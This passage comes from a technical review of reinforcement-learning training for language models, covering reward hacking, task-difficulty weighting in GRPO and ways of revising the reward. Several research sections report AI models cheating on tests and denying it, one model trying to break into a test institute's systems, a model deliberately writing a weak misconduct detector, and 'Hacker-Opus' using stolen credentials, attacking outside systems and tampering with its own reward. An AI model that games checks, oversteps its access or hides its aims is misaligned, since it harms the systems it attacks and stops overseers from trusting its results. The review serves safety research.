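Such instructions do not always help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's results from testing different prompts on one task. The cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt, 70% with an instruction not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. Asking a model to respect a task's purpose is therefore a poor substitute for fixing the task.

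Difficult tasks have also exposed cheating in the newest models. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute regards the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In the most serious case, a model tried to gain access to the institute's systems during a task that a configuration error had made impossible.

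More capable models can solve more tasks honestly, so they have less reason to cheat, but they can also find flaws in a reward that weaker models miss. Users then give them harder tasks, which they may again be unable to solve honestly. Nobody has yet compared commercial models that differ in capability but were otherwise trained identically, so the net effect on cheating is unknown. Developers of a coding assistant would learn more from measuring how often it cheats on the hardest bugs it now receives than from an old test it passes easily.

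### What a model learns from flawed environments

If a flaw stays in a training environment, a model might learn only to exploit that flaw, or it might learn that cheating in general earns reward. Anthropic has run two large experiments on this question.

In the first study, published in November 2025, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate rewards. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production work that were vulnerable to such manipulation. In the main runs, they kept only tasks that the model found hard to solve honestly, which made it learn to cheat sooner. To test the model at different stages of training, they used simple questions, simulated situations and a realistic coding job that it could sabotage.

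The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and concealed its aims. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misconduct. Two released models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no such behaviour in the same tests.

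Ordinary training on human preferences afterwards was only partly successful, because the model behaved well in conversation but continued to misbehave in programming tasks. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did safety training on a wider range of situations.

Later work suggests that reward hacking does not always lead to this wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports reward hacking without the severe effects when reinforcement learning was the only training. It also describes a reproduction by the AI Security Institute, which used open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Those models consistently learned to cheat, but they showed the wider misbehaviour less consistently. The hints in Anthropic's first experiment, or something about its model and environments, may therefore have contributed to the result.

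Cheating can also spread from minor matters to serious ones without reinforcement learning. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of cheating that did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the cheating carry over.

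Anthropic's second experiment, in August 2026, was closer to normal training. To approximate a training run by a developer who had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking, researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments known to be hackable. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

Hacker-Opus learned to cheat during training and went much further in simulated cybersecurity tests, where it left the area it was supposed to work in, used stolen credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward, and it would give dangerous biological advice when a grader would reward that. The version before this training never made an unauthorised attack in these tests, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

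The model appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader and misconduct would bring no reward, so it would have passed a review that consisted of ordinary conversations. To detect this kind of change, developers have to include tests where the model can see how it will be scored and could gain by cheating, and read records of the training.

Unlike in the first experiment, the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. They also did not find that the model sought reward beyond its current attempt. The ratchet effect would require that kind of foresight, so the result does not support the idea that a model that has learned to cheat will also hold back to keep its tasks easy.

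All 80 environments had a known flaw. Normal training mixes sound and flawed environments, and the experiment does not show how many flawed ones it takes to produce this behaviour. The attacks also took place in simulations, some of them modelled on real incidents. The researchers conclude only tentatively that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to those incidents.

### Inoculation prompting

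Finding and repairing every flawed environment is difficult, so Anthropic also tried to change what a model learns from the flaws that remain. In inoculation prompting, developers keep the environment and its reward unchanged but add a training instruction that explicitly allows the model to exploit the scoring. They omit this instruction when people use the model.

The proposed explanation is that the effect of rewarding cheating depends on whether the instructions forbid it. Suppose a coding assistant makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and the three that cheat pass the tests. If the instructions forbid cheating, the algorithm makes both the trick and disobeying the developers more probable. If the instructions allow cheating, the assistant still learns the trick, but it does so without disobeying, so it has less reason to connect the trick with deception or sabotage.

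Results from the November 2025 experiment fit this account. The Decoder reports that instructions encouraging cheating greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating produced much more of it. Anthropic says it already uses the first kind of instruction. The warnings backfired because training still rewarded cheating, so a developer who forbids cheating without fixing the reward may make matters worse.

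Developers can use inoculation prompting without knowing where the flaws are. But it doesn't make the reward any more valid, and attempts that cheat still crowd out attempts that solve the task. In the bug example, the algorithm would reinforce three tricks and no repairs, whatever the instructions allowed. The Hacker-Opus researchers therefore recommend it for cheating that gets past other defences, alongside deliberately searching environments for flaws and monitoring training records.

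## Experiments on how training effort is spread over easy and hard tasks

A reward can be valid on every task and still train a model poorly if the model can no longer learn anything from most of the tasks. The training algorithm also gives some tasks more influence than others, and the balance changes as the model improves.

### How group-relative training weighs tasks

Group-relative training scores several answers to one task, usually 8 or 16, and subtracts the group's average from each score. A standard form of it, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. With $r_i$ for the score of answer $i$ and $G$ for the number of answers, the result is the answer's advantage:

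$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The further an advantage is from zero, the more strongly training changes the probability of that answer.

When the coding assistant fixes a bug in three of eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.484, so dividing by it turns the differences of 0.625 and −0.375 into advantages of 1.29 and −0.77. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

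For a task that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance that eight independent attempts all get the same score is $p^8+(1-p)^8$.

| Success rate | Chance of equal scores, 8 attempts | Chance of equal scores, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% |

A set of tasks that the model initially solves half the time therefore loses most of its signal once the model has nearly mastered them. Sampling more answers per task delays this, but it takes more computation and makes little difference once the model succeeds 99% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a 32-billion-parameter model, found that the share of tasks for which every sampled answer was correct kept rising during training. Fewer tasks then contributed to each update, which made the updates smaller and noisier.

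### The difficulty bias

GRPO also weights the remaining tasks unevenly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves, because their scores vary least. They call this a question-level difficulty bias. The last two columns below sum the absolute values of all eight advantages.

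| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Total with division | Total without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 | 1.75 |

A group with seven correct answers has 44% of the total of an evenly split group without the division, and 66% with it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, makes the stronger claim that GRPO is loudest about tasks that are almost decided. That is true of the one wrong answer among seven correct ones, but the evenly split group still has the larger total.

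*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact weight for very large groups. A small improvement in the success rate $p$ counts for

$$w(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 90% and 10 at 99%. GRPO therefore values a rise from 98.5% to 99.5% about five times as much as a rise from 49.5% to 50.5%, whereas without the division they count equally. Both versions would eventually lead to a model that solves every task, so the difference matters because real training stops earlier.

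Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It removes the division by the standard deviation and the division by answer length, which had reduced the penalty per word for long wrong answers. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the corrected version wrote much shorter wrong answers and reached similar accuracy. The researchers removed both divisions at once, and the improvement was in length, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much harm the difficulty bias does. Removing the division by the standard deviation also changes the overall strength of training. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that it shrinks the advantages nearly threefold in a group of eight with one correct answer.

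A different error remains after this correction. The algorithm estimates the model's success rate from a few answers, and it learns only from groups with mixed results. Suppose the coding assistant fixes a certain bug 5% of the time. At that rate, a correct fix should get an advantage of 4.4, but in a group of eight it can get at most 2.65. If the assistant fixes a bug 95% of the time, a correct fix should get 0.23, but in a mixed group of eight it gets at least 0.38. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, in general, GRPO gives too little credit for correct answers to hard tasks and too much for correct answers to sufficiently easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this.

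### Discarding tasks that teach nothing

*DAPO* discards tasks on which all the model's answers get the same score. Its method, called dynamic sampling, keeps drawing tasks until it has a full batch in which every task has both correct and incorrect answers. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 when the researchers added dynamic sampling. This was the largest gain from any of their changes, but they added it last, so the gain may have depended on the earlier changes.

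Dynamic sampling adjusts to the current model without anyone reviewing the tasks, but generating the discarded answers takes time. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to three to nine times as many answers for each batch. *DAPO* argues that the extra answers need not slow training, because a few very long answers usually determine how long each step takes, and its model reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling. By contrast, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which dynamic sampling held back further improvement compared with training without it.

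The method also discards most hard tasks. If the coding assistant fixes a bug 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, so the system usually drops the bug. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 73%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore proposes giving harder tasks more attempts instead of replacing them with moderately difficult ones.

When a hard task passes the filter, the model may learn mainly what to avoid. A rare correct answer is always grouped with wrong ones, so filtering hardly changes its average effect. Most wrong answers to a hard task come from groups where every answer is wrong. Those groups have no effect on training, and removing them makes the average penalty for the remaining wrong answers much larger. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that this imbalance grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero, and argues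 that it makes training on hard tasks inefficient.

### Rewards that barely separate the answers

A reward model scores answers on a continuous scale, so eight answers rarely get the same score, but their scores may still be too close together for the policy to learn much from them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this using reward variance, which measures how much the reward varies across the answers the current policy is likely to give. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher. The result holds even for a reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly.

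Experiments tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model in place of human judgement as the true reward. One training reward ranked answers perfectly but had a variance of only 0.11, while less accurate reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The language model improved much more slowly when trained on the reward with perfect rankings. In the first few passes through the data, one less accurate reward model even worked better than training directly on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, improvement under the less accurate rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse because of reward hacking.

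Variance predicted early improvement better than accuracy did, and a combination of the two predicted it better still, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, including the perfect ranker that the researchers had built to have low variance. Variance also depends on the policy as well as the reward. Razin and colleagues proved that one policy can improve quickly under a reward while another improves very slowly under the same reward. When they trained several language models with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model that worked for last year's policy will separate the answers of this year's policy.

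### When one kind of task dominates

Developers usually train a model on several kinds of task at once. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured how much each kind changed the model. They used GRPO on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and sampled every kind of task equally often. For each, they recorded the size of the gradient, the change to the model's weights that its answers call for, and the learning gain. The gain at step $t$ is the average training reward over the next $s$ steps minus the average over the previous $s$:

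$$\text{Gain}(t)=\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}R_{t+i}-\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}R_{t-i}$$

In a mixture of programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, programming had squared gradients up to 15 times as large as those for mathematics, yet it had one of the smallest gains. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, simple arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those for the other two. Its gradients were therefore up to 5.7 times as long, which is like using a learning rate 5.7 times as high for arithmetic. In the second half of training, arithmetic had the smallest gains of the three.

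In the arithmetic result, effort clearly went to an easy task on which the model had little left to learn. But programming was one of the harder tasks in the other mixture, so difficulty alone doesn't determine which task dominates. Wu and colleagues found that rewards, advantages and answer lengths didn't explain the differences between tasks either. They also tried sampling tasks in proportion to their gradients, which should help if large gradients indicate more to learn. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the broad mixture and from 69.7% to 66.0% on mathematics, although one smaller model improved slightly on mathematics.

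Another approach is to give more weight to tasks the model does badly. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three kinds of puzzle and moved effort away from the one it already did well. Accuracy improved both on the worst task and on average, and the method needed half as many steps as others to reach set levels of accuracy on the worst task. *Chem-R* (2025), which trains a chemistry model, found that simple mixing favoured tasks that were easier or had more data, so it also sampled tasks more often if the model did badly on them. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains a model to operate computer programs, splits its training budget between the original mix and weak areas, so that the model keeps practising everything. If there are too few results to identify the weak areas reliably, the whole budget goes to the original mix.

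### Losses on hard tasks and in the variety of answers

Training on familiar tasks may also make a model worse at tasks it previously solved only occasionally. Researchers measure this with Pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. For a task with success rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, its Pass@1 is 1% but its Pass@256 is 92%, so Pass@256 is sensitive to whether the model can solve the task at all.

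In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the same mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The weight of problems that the model solved in at least seven of the eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on a separate test stayed at about 72%. On two harder tests, Pass@1 barely changed between the fifth and twentieth passes, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6% even though the training score kept rising.

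In another run, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong. This raised Pass@256 above the original model's level on difficult tests. GRPO would get no training signal from such groups, but Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer as −1, so training can make that answer less likely without comparing it with a better one. The higher the success rate of the problems used for updates, the more Pass@256 fell.

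Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, examined how learning one problem affects others. When the algorithm trains on answer $y$ to problem $x$, the change in the log-probability of answer $y'$ to problem $x'$ is approximately

$$\eta\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big]\,A(x,y),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $A$ is the advantage of $y$. The term in brackets compares the changes to the weights that would make each answer more probable. If those changes conflict, reinforcing one answer suppresses the other. In their experiments, the original model's correct answers to other problems became less probable as training went on. Average accuracy rose, but Pass@256 fell below the original model's level after about 300 steps. Problems that the model already solved often gained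 most, and problems with rare successes lost ground and then produced even fewer successes to learn from. Training only on problems with a low success rate, together with a term that preserves earlier behaviour, improved Pass@$k$.

Other results suggest that such losses are limited. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared six pairs of models before and after training and found that the trained models kept about 93% to 99% of the questions the originals could solve. The trained models lost more questions than they gained, but they became much more reliable. On one counting task, the trained model succeeded 28% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 4% for the original. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model reached 30% and the original 40%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary training raised Pass@256 for some combinations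 of model and test and lowered it for others.

Users who ask a coding assistant for one fix will prefer the more reliable model, even if its Pass@256 is lower. The lower Pass@256 matters more to developers who plan to train the model further on harder bugs, because the algorithm needs occasional successes to reinforce.

### Task mixes that follow the model

Several developers now adjust task difficulty to the model's current ability. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes setting every environment to a difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers replaced questions that the model had mastered with harder ones. In the smaller version, which used 13,100 questions per pass, the model did better than one trained on 100,000 random questions and as well as models trained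 on 100,000 questions with the easy ones removed. Adjusting a fixed set of questions to the model therefore saved a great deal of computation.

A one-time measurement of difficulty goes out of date during training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 school mathematics problems while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the start, they classed 270 problems as medium difficulty, meaning the model solved them between 37.5% and 62.5% of the time. Only 56 of those were still medium at the end. The order from easy to hard changed much less, so a sorted list remained roughly right even though most of the problems in its middle section were no longer medium.

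They then compared several ways of choosing problems, with three runs of each.

| Problems used for training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All problems, no selection | 64.4% |
| Problems currently of medium difficulty | 64.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard, set before training | 65.2% |
| Gradual move to moderately hard problems (2 to 4 correct out of 8) | 65.9% |
| Further move to harder problems (1 to 3 correct out of 8) | 64.1% |

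Selecting the problems with the strongest learning signal was hardly better than no selection, and the outdated fixed order did better than both. Moving to harder problems helped only up to a point. The differences are small and come from one small model on one kind of task. But the results suggest that an outdated task list doesn't necessarily do much harm, and that a more informative score doesn't guarantee a better model.

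Theory gives some support for choosing tasks to suit the model. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) proves that a learner can need exponentially fewer worked examples if it requests them where it currently makes mistakes than if it is given a fixed set. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) adds the condition that a sequence of easier tasks saves effort only if all its stages together are no harder, up to a constant factor, than going straight to the final task.

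*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that ordering synthetic reasoning tasks by difficulty did not consistently improve performance on new tasks, but it tested only orders fixed in advance. *Actor-Curator* (2026) trains a second model to select tasks that improve the first. It reports better results than random selection on most tests, but it compares only the best scores within the first 100 steps, so the lead may come from faster learning and disappear later.

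### When harder tasks add little or invite cheating

Training on easy tasks can improve results on hard tests. Liu and colleagues trained a mathematics model on four sets of questions, ranging from basic algebra to competition problems. With the prompt format that suited the model, simple school questions gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on harder tests. Removing every easy task would therefore have excluded the best training set. The researchers suggest that training reinforced reasoning the model had already learned, so it didn't need difficult material.

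Harder tasks also increase the risk of cheating. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that models exploited weaknesses in mechanical checks more often as tasks became more complex, and that training could directly cause this. Thaman's benchmark showed a similar increase in exploits on harder variants.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives the largest advantage to a lone success. Suppose the coding assistant passes the tests by a trick in 2% of attempts at any bug. On a bug that it fixes honestly 50% of the time, about 4% of passing attempts are tricks. On a bug that it fixes honestly 1% of the time, two-thirds of passing attempts are tricks, and a trick gets an advantage of 2.65 if the other seven attempts at the bug fail. A developer who shifts training towards harder bugs without checking the tests may therefore teach the assistant more about cheating on tests than about fixing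 bugs.

### What a re-audit of the task mix should measure

The first measurement is the current model's success rate on each task, together with the share of groups where every answer passes and the share where every answer fails. These two shares should be treated differently, because the model may need no more training on tasks it always passes but may still need more attempts or easier preparation for tasks it always fails. Some of the tasks that always fail may also be broken. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A task with a true success rate of 50% produces three to five successes in eight attempts only 71% of the time. With 32 attempts, the measured rate falls within the same range, 37.5% to 62.5%, 89% of the time.

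Training produces these figures as a by-product, but only for tasks still in the mix. Developers should also retest a sample of retired tasks, since learning one task can make the model worse at another. Fixed cut-offs for retiring tasks also need review. *MATCH* (2026) criticises an earlier method for training models to use software tools because its thresholds stayed the same while the model improved, so it gradually stopped selecting the most informative tasks. Success rates are less useful where the reward isn't a simple pass or fail. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) points out that many selection methods assume that answers can be checked mechanically, and instead measures how well a rubric distinguishes between the current model's answers.

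Developers can compare the size of the gradient with the learning gain for each kind of task. Wu and colleagues calculated gains from the training reward, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the training reward kept rising after test accuracy had stopped improving, so calculating gains on tasks outside the training set is safer. Measuring Pass@1 and Pass@$k$ on those tasks would also show whether the model is becoming more reliable while losing rare successes.

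Developers also need to read passing attempts on the hardest tasks, where cheating makes up the largest share of successes. They need to compare the task mix with what users currently ask for, too. If the coding assistant's users now want web pages, a set of bug fixes is the wrong set even if the model's success rate on it is an ideal 50%. Before adopting a new mix, developers can train one copy of the model on it and another on the old mix, using the same amount of computation. An outdated order did well in Li and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason to make that comparison.

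## Experiments on revising the reward during training

Several research groups have changed how a policy's answers are rewarded during training, rather than which tasks it trains on, and compared the results with training on a fixed reward. They have done this with reward models, hand-written rewards and rubrics.

### Fresh judgements for a reward model

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies for video games and simulated robots using a reward model that learned from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People kept comparing new clips as the policy changed. When the researchers gathered comparisons only at the start, some policies behaved strangely. In the table-tennis game Pong, a policy could learn to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

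Anthropic applied the same idea to language models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It updated its reward models and policies about once a week, using new human comparisons of answers from recent policies. The updates added more comparisons as well as newer ones, so Anthropic also compared models trained on equal amounts of data. People still preferred the model whose data included answers from later policies.

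A reward model updated while training one policy may not work for training another. In *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney and colleagues (2023) tried to train new policies from scratch using learned rewards that had already been used to train an earlier policy. This sometimes failed in small grid worlds and simulated control tasks, and the severity depended on the reward model's design and the behaviour in its training data. A developer who wants to reuse an updated reward model for the next policy therefore needs to test it by training a new policy, because the old policy's success is only weak evidence that the reward model will work again.

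### Reweighting old judgements

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) looked for a way to update a reward model without collecting more comparisons.

They start from the fact that people usually compare answers written by the starting model, $\pi^1$, while the reward model later has to score answers from a changed policy, $\pi^i$. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward-model settings that best predict people's choices between the starting model's answers, and $\theta^*$ the settings that best predict their choices between the current policy's answers. With $\mathcal L^{\pi^i}$ for the prediction error on the current policy's answers,

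$$\mathcal L^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ)\;\ge\;\mathcal L^{\pi^i}(\theta^*).$$

Collecting more comparisons of old answers brings the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$, which is the wrong target. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because its error remains even with unlimited data.

Fitting a straight line to the curve $y=x^2$ has the same problem. The best line for values of $x$ between 0 and 1 predicts 2.8 at $x=3$, where the true value is 9, and adding more points between 0 and 1 will not help. The best line for values between 2 and 3 predicts 8.8 at $x=3$. The argument depends on the line being too simple for the curve, and it applies to reward models because they likewise cannot reproduce human judgement exactly.

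The proposed correction gives each old comparison a weight that reflects how likely the current policy is to write the two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$w=\frac{\pi^i(a_1)\,\pi^i(a_2)}{\pi^1(a_1)\,\pi^1(a_2)}.$$

A comparison counts nine times as much if both answers are now three times as likely as before, and a quarter as much if both are half as likely. The developer then retrains the reward model on the weighted comparisons. To calculate the weights, the developer must know how probable each answer was under the model that wrote it, which rules out comparisons of answers from unknown sources.

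A reward model with 8 billion parameters replaced human judges, as in the work on overoptimisation curves. Ackermann and colleagues retrained the smaller reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, since the updated reward model should be most accurate near that policy. The table shows the share of answers that the large reward model preferred to the reference answers in the dataset.

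| Policy and task | Fixed reward model | Reward model retrained twice |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

A further test on one model used GPT-4.1 nano for both the training comparisons and the final verdicts. It gave a similar improvement, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

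The evidence that the reweighting caused these gains is weaker. In a single run with the smallest model, ordinary training reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came without any change to the reward model. The other 4.2 points could partly be due to chance, because the standard deviation between runs of ordinary training was 2.7 points.

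The weights were also very mild in practice. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the raw weights can be enormous. If two answers have 106 tokens each and every token becomes 10% more likely, the weight for the pair is about 600 million, and a few such pairs would dominate the training. To prevent this, the researchers capped the ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, so no comparison counted as much as 1% more than it had originally. Comparisons of answers that had become very unlikely could lose somewhat more weight than that. The theory concerns the full weights, so it doesn't establish how much such a small correction should help.

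Another method in the same experiments sampled new answers from the current policy and labelled them automatically. It grouped answers with the same meaning, then treated those in the largest group as better than the others. With the smallest model, it reached 57.1% on summaries, below the 62.9% for the fixed reward model, though its results varied widely between runs. Adding new answers may therefore worsen results if their labels are unreliable.

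### Repairing a hand-written reward

A reward that somebody wrote by hand may be right about most behaviour and badly wrong about a little. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written reward $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g_t(s,a,s').$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next situation. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. It then learns a new correction from all the comparisons so far.

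One test uses a robot that should water every tomato plant in a small grid. The written reward is also high when the robot stands at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered even if they are dry. The trained robot goes to the sprinkler and stays there, while the reference policy waters some of the tomatoes. If a judge prefers the reference policy's behaviour, this shows that the written reward ranks the two wrongly. Either raising the reward for watering or lowering it for standing at the sprinkler could fix the ranking, and the method favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour. It is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it already matches the judge's preferences.

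The researchers tested this on the tomato grid and on three tasks from the same family as Pan and colleagues' experiments: highway traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. After the first round of comparisons, no alternative did better than the method at any stage in any of the four tasks. In every task except traffic, the method was significantly better than all the alternatives at some stage. The final policies also outperformed the reference policies, and the method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random.

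The choice of which attempts to compare was important. An alternative method also learned a correction to the written reward, but compared only attempts by the current policy. In the tomato grid, all of those attempts headed for the sprinkler. Attempts that watered more plants on the way won the comparisons, so the correction raised the reward for that part of the grid and the robot never explored the rest. A developer who samples only a policy's usual answers could miss better behaviour for the same reason.

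The repaired rewards could reliably train new policies from different random starting points, which is one of the checks that McKinney and colleagues' results show are needed. Policies trained for longer on the repaired reward did as well or better in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The written reward for the insulin task put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health, and the repair reduced that error enough for the original length of training but not for longer training. A developer who extends a training run therefore needs to check a repaired reward again.

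The method's guarantee about true reward, described earlier, does not rule out this decline, because it assumes error-free comparisons and a policy that is optimal for each repaired reward. The experiments used noisy comparisons and limited training. They also simulated the comparisons from the true reward, using 361 per round for the tomato grid and 6,241 per round for the pandemic task. Real judges would be expensive at that scale and might make systematic errors that the simulation left out.

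### Rubrics that grow during training

Adding a line to a rubric is easier than retraining a reward model. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes OnlineRubrics, a method in which a language model compares answers from the current policy with those from a reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria. If a coding assistant started hiding error messages so that its programs appeared to work, this comparison could produce the criterion "reports errors to the user". The paper reports improvements of up to 8% over training on fixed rubrics.

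*DR Tulu* uses changing rubrics to train a model that writes long research answers. After each training step, a language model reads the current policy's answers and adds positive or negative criteria to the rubric for each question. The system then drops criteria that no longer distinguish between the answers and limits the number that remain.

Both methods change what the grader looks for, but a reward can also fail because of how the grader scores the criteria or combines the scores. Li and colleagues tested whether changing the criteria is enough by adapting *DR Tulu*'s method to creative and practical writing and to roleplay, where a model plays a character in a conversation. The adapted method did slightly worse than fixed rubrics on both writing and roleplay. This shows that changing a rubric doesn't always beat keeping it fixed, though the experiment didn't test *DR Tulu* on the research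 questions it was designed for.

### How EvoRS revises a reward

EvoRS, Li and colleagues' method, can revise the criteria, the scoring method and the rule for combining scores, which it stores as a graph of scoring steps. An agent called the designer, based on GPT-5.4, proposes changes to the graph, and a separate model, Qwen3.5-27B, grades the answers. The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B for 120 training steps. At each training step, the model wrote four answers to each of 32 prompts.

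Training pauses for a review every five steps. The designer reads recent answers along with the score from each part of the reward, looks for patterns, and identifies the main fault and its probable source. If the designer finds no clear fault, it leaves the reward unchanged. Otherwise, it drafts several different repairs. It can make only certain kinds of edit, such as rewording a criterion, adding a scoring step or changing a weight, and software rejects any edit that would produce an invalid graph.

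The system then uses the current reward and each candidate to score the same recent answers. By default, it uses answers to 12 prompts: three with low scores, three with high scores, three with widely varying scores and three chosen at random. Because the answers are identical, any difference in scores must come from the reward or from noise in the grading.

A candidate reward must run without errors on every case and keep the scores spread out enough for training. None of the reliability measures, which include bias, stability and the risk of hacking, may fall by 0.05 or more. From the candidates that pass these checks, the system picks the one that best repairs the fault without disturbing the scores of good answers. If none is better than the current reward, it rejects them all. It records the outcome either way, so the designer can avoid repeating a failed repair.

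In one writing run, the designer found that many answers contained word counts, unfilled placeholders or scraps of a template, and that some of them still scored highly. At step 15, it added a check for these faults and multiplied the existing score by the result:

$$r_{\text{final}}=h_{\text{base}}\cdot h_{\text{guard}},\qquad h_{\text{guard}}\le 1.$$

An answer with a base score of 0.8 and a guard score of 0.5 would now get 0.4. Multiplying the two scores means the check can only lower the base score, so an answer can't earn extra credit for being free of placeholders.

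The system rejected other changes in the same run. At step 50, it rejected a stricter penalty for padding because it would have brought the scores for each prompt closer together. At step 60, it rejected a penalty for mixing writing systems because it also penalized legitimate technical text. Ten of the first fourteen reviews changed the reward.

For roleplay, the designer found a group of substantially different answers that scored within about 0.01 of one another. Several long, polished answers scored well even though their characters did little, so the designer rewrote the criteria to favour actions with consequences in the scene. On the replayed answers, the average gap between a prompt's best and worst scores rose from 0.197 to 0.218.

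### What EvoRS achieved

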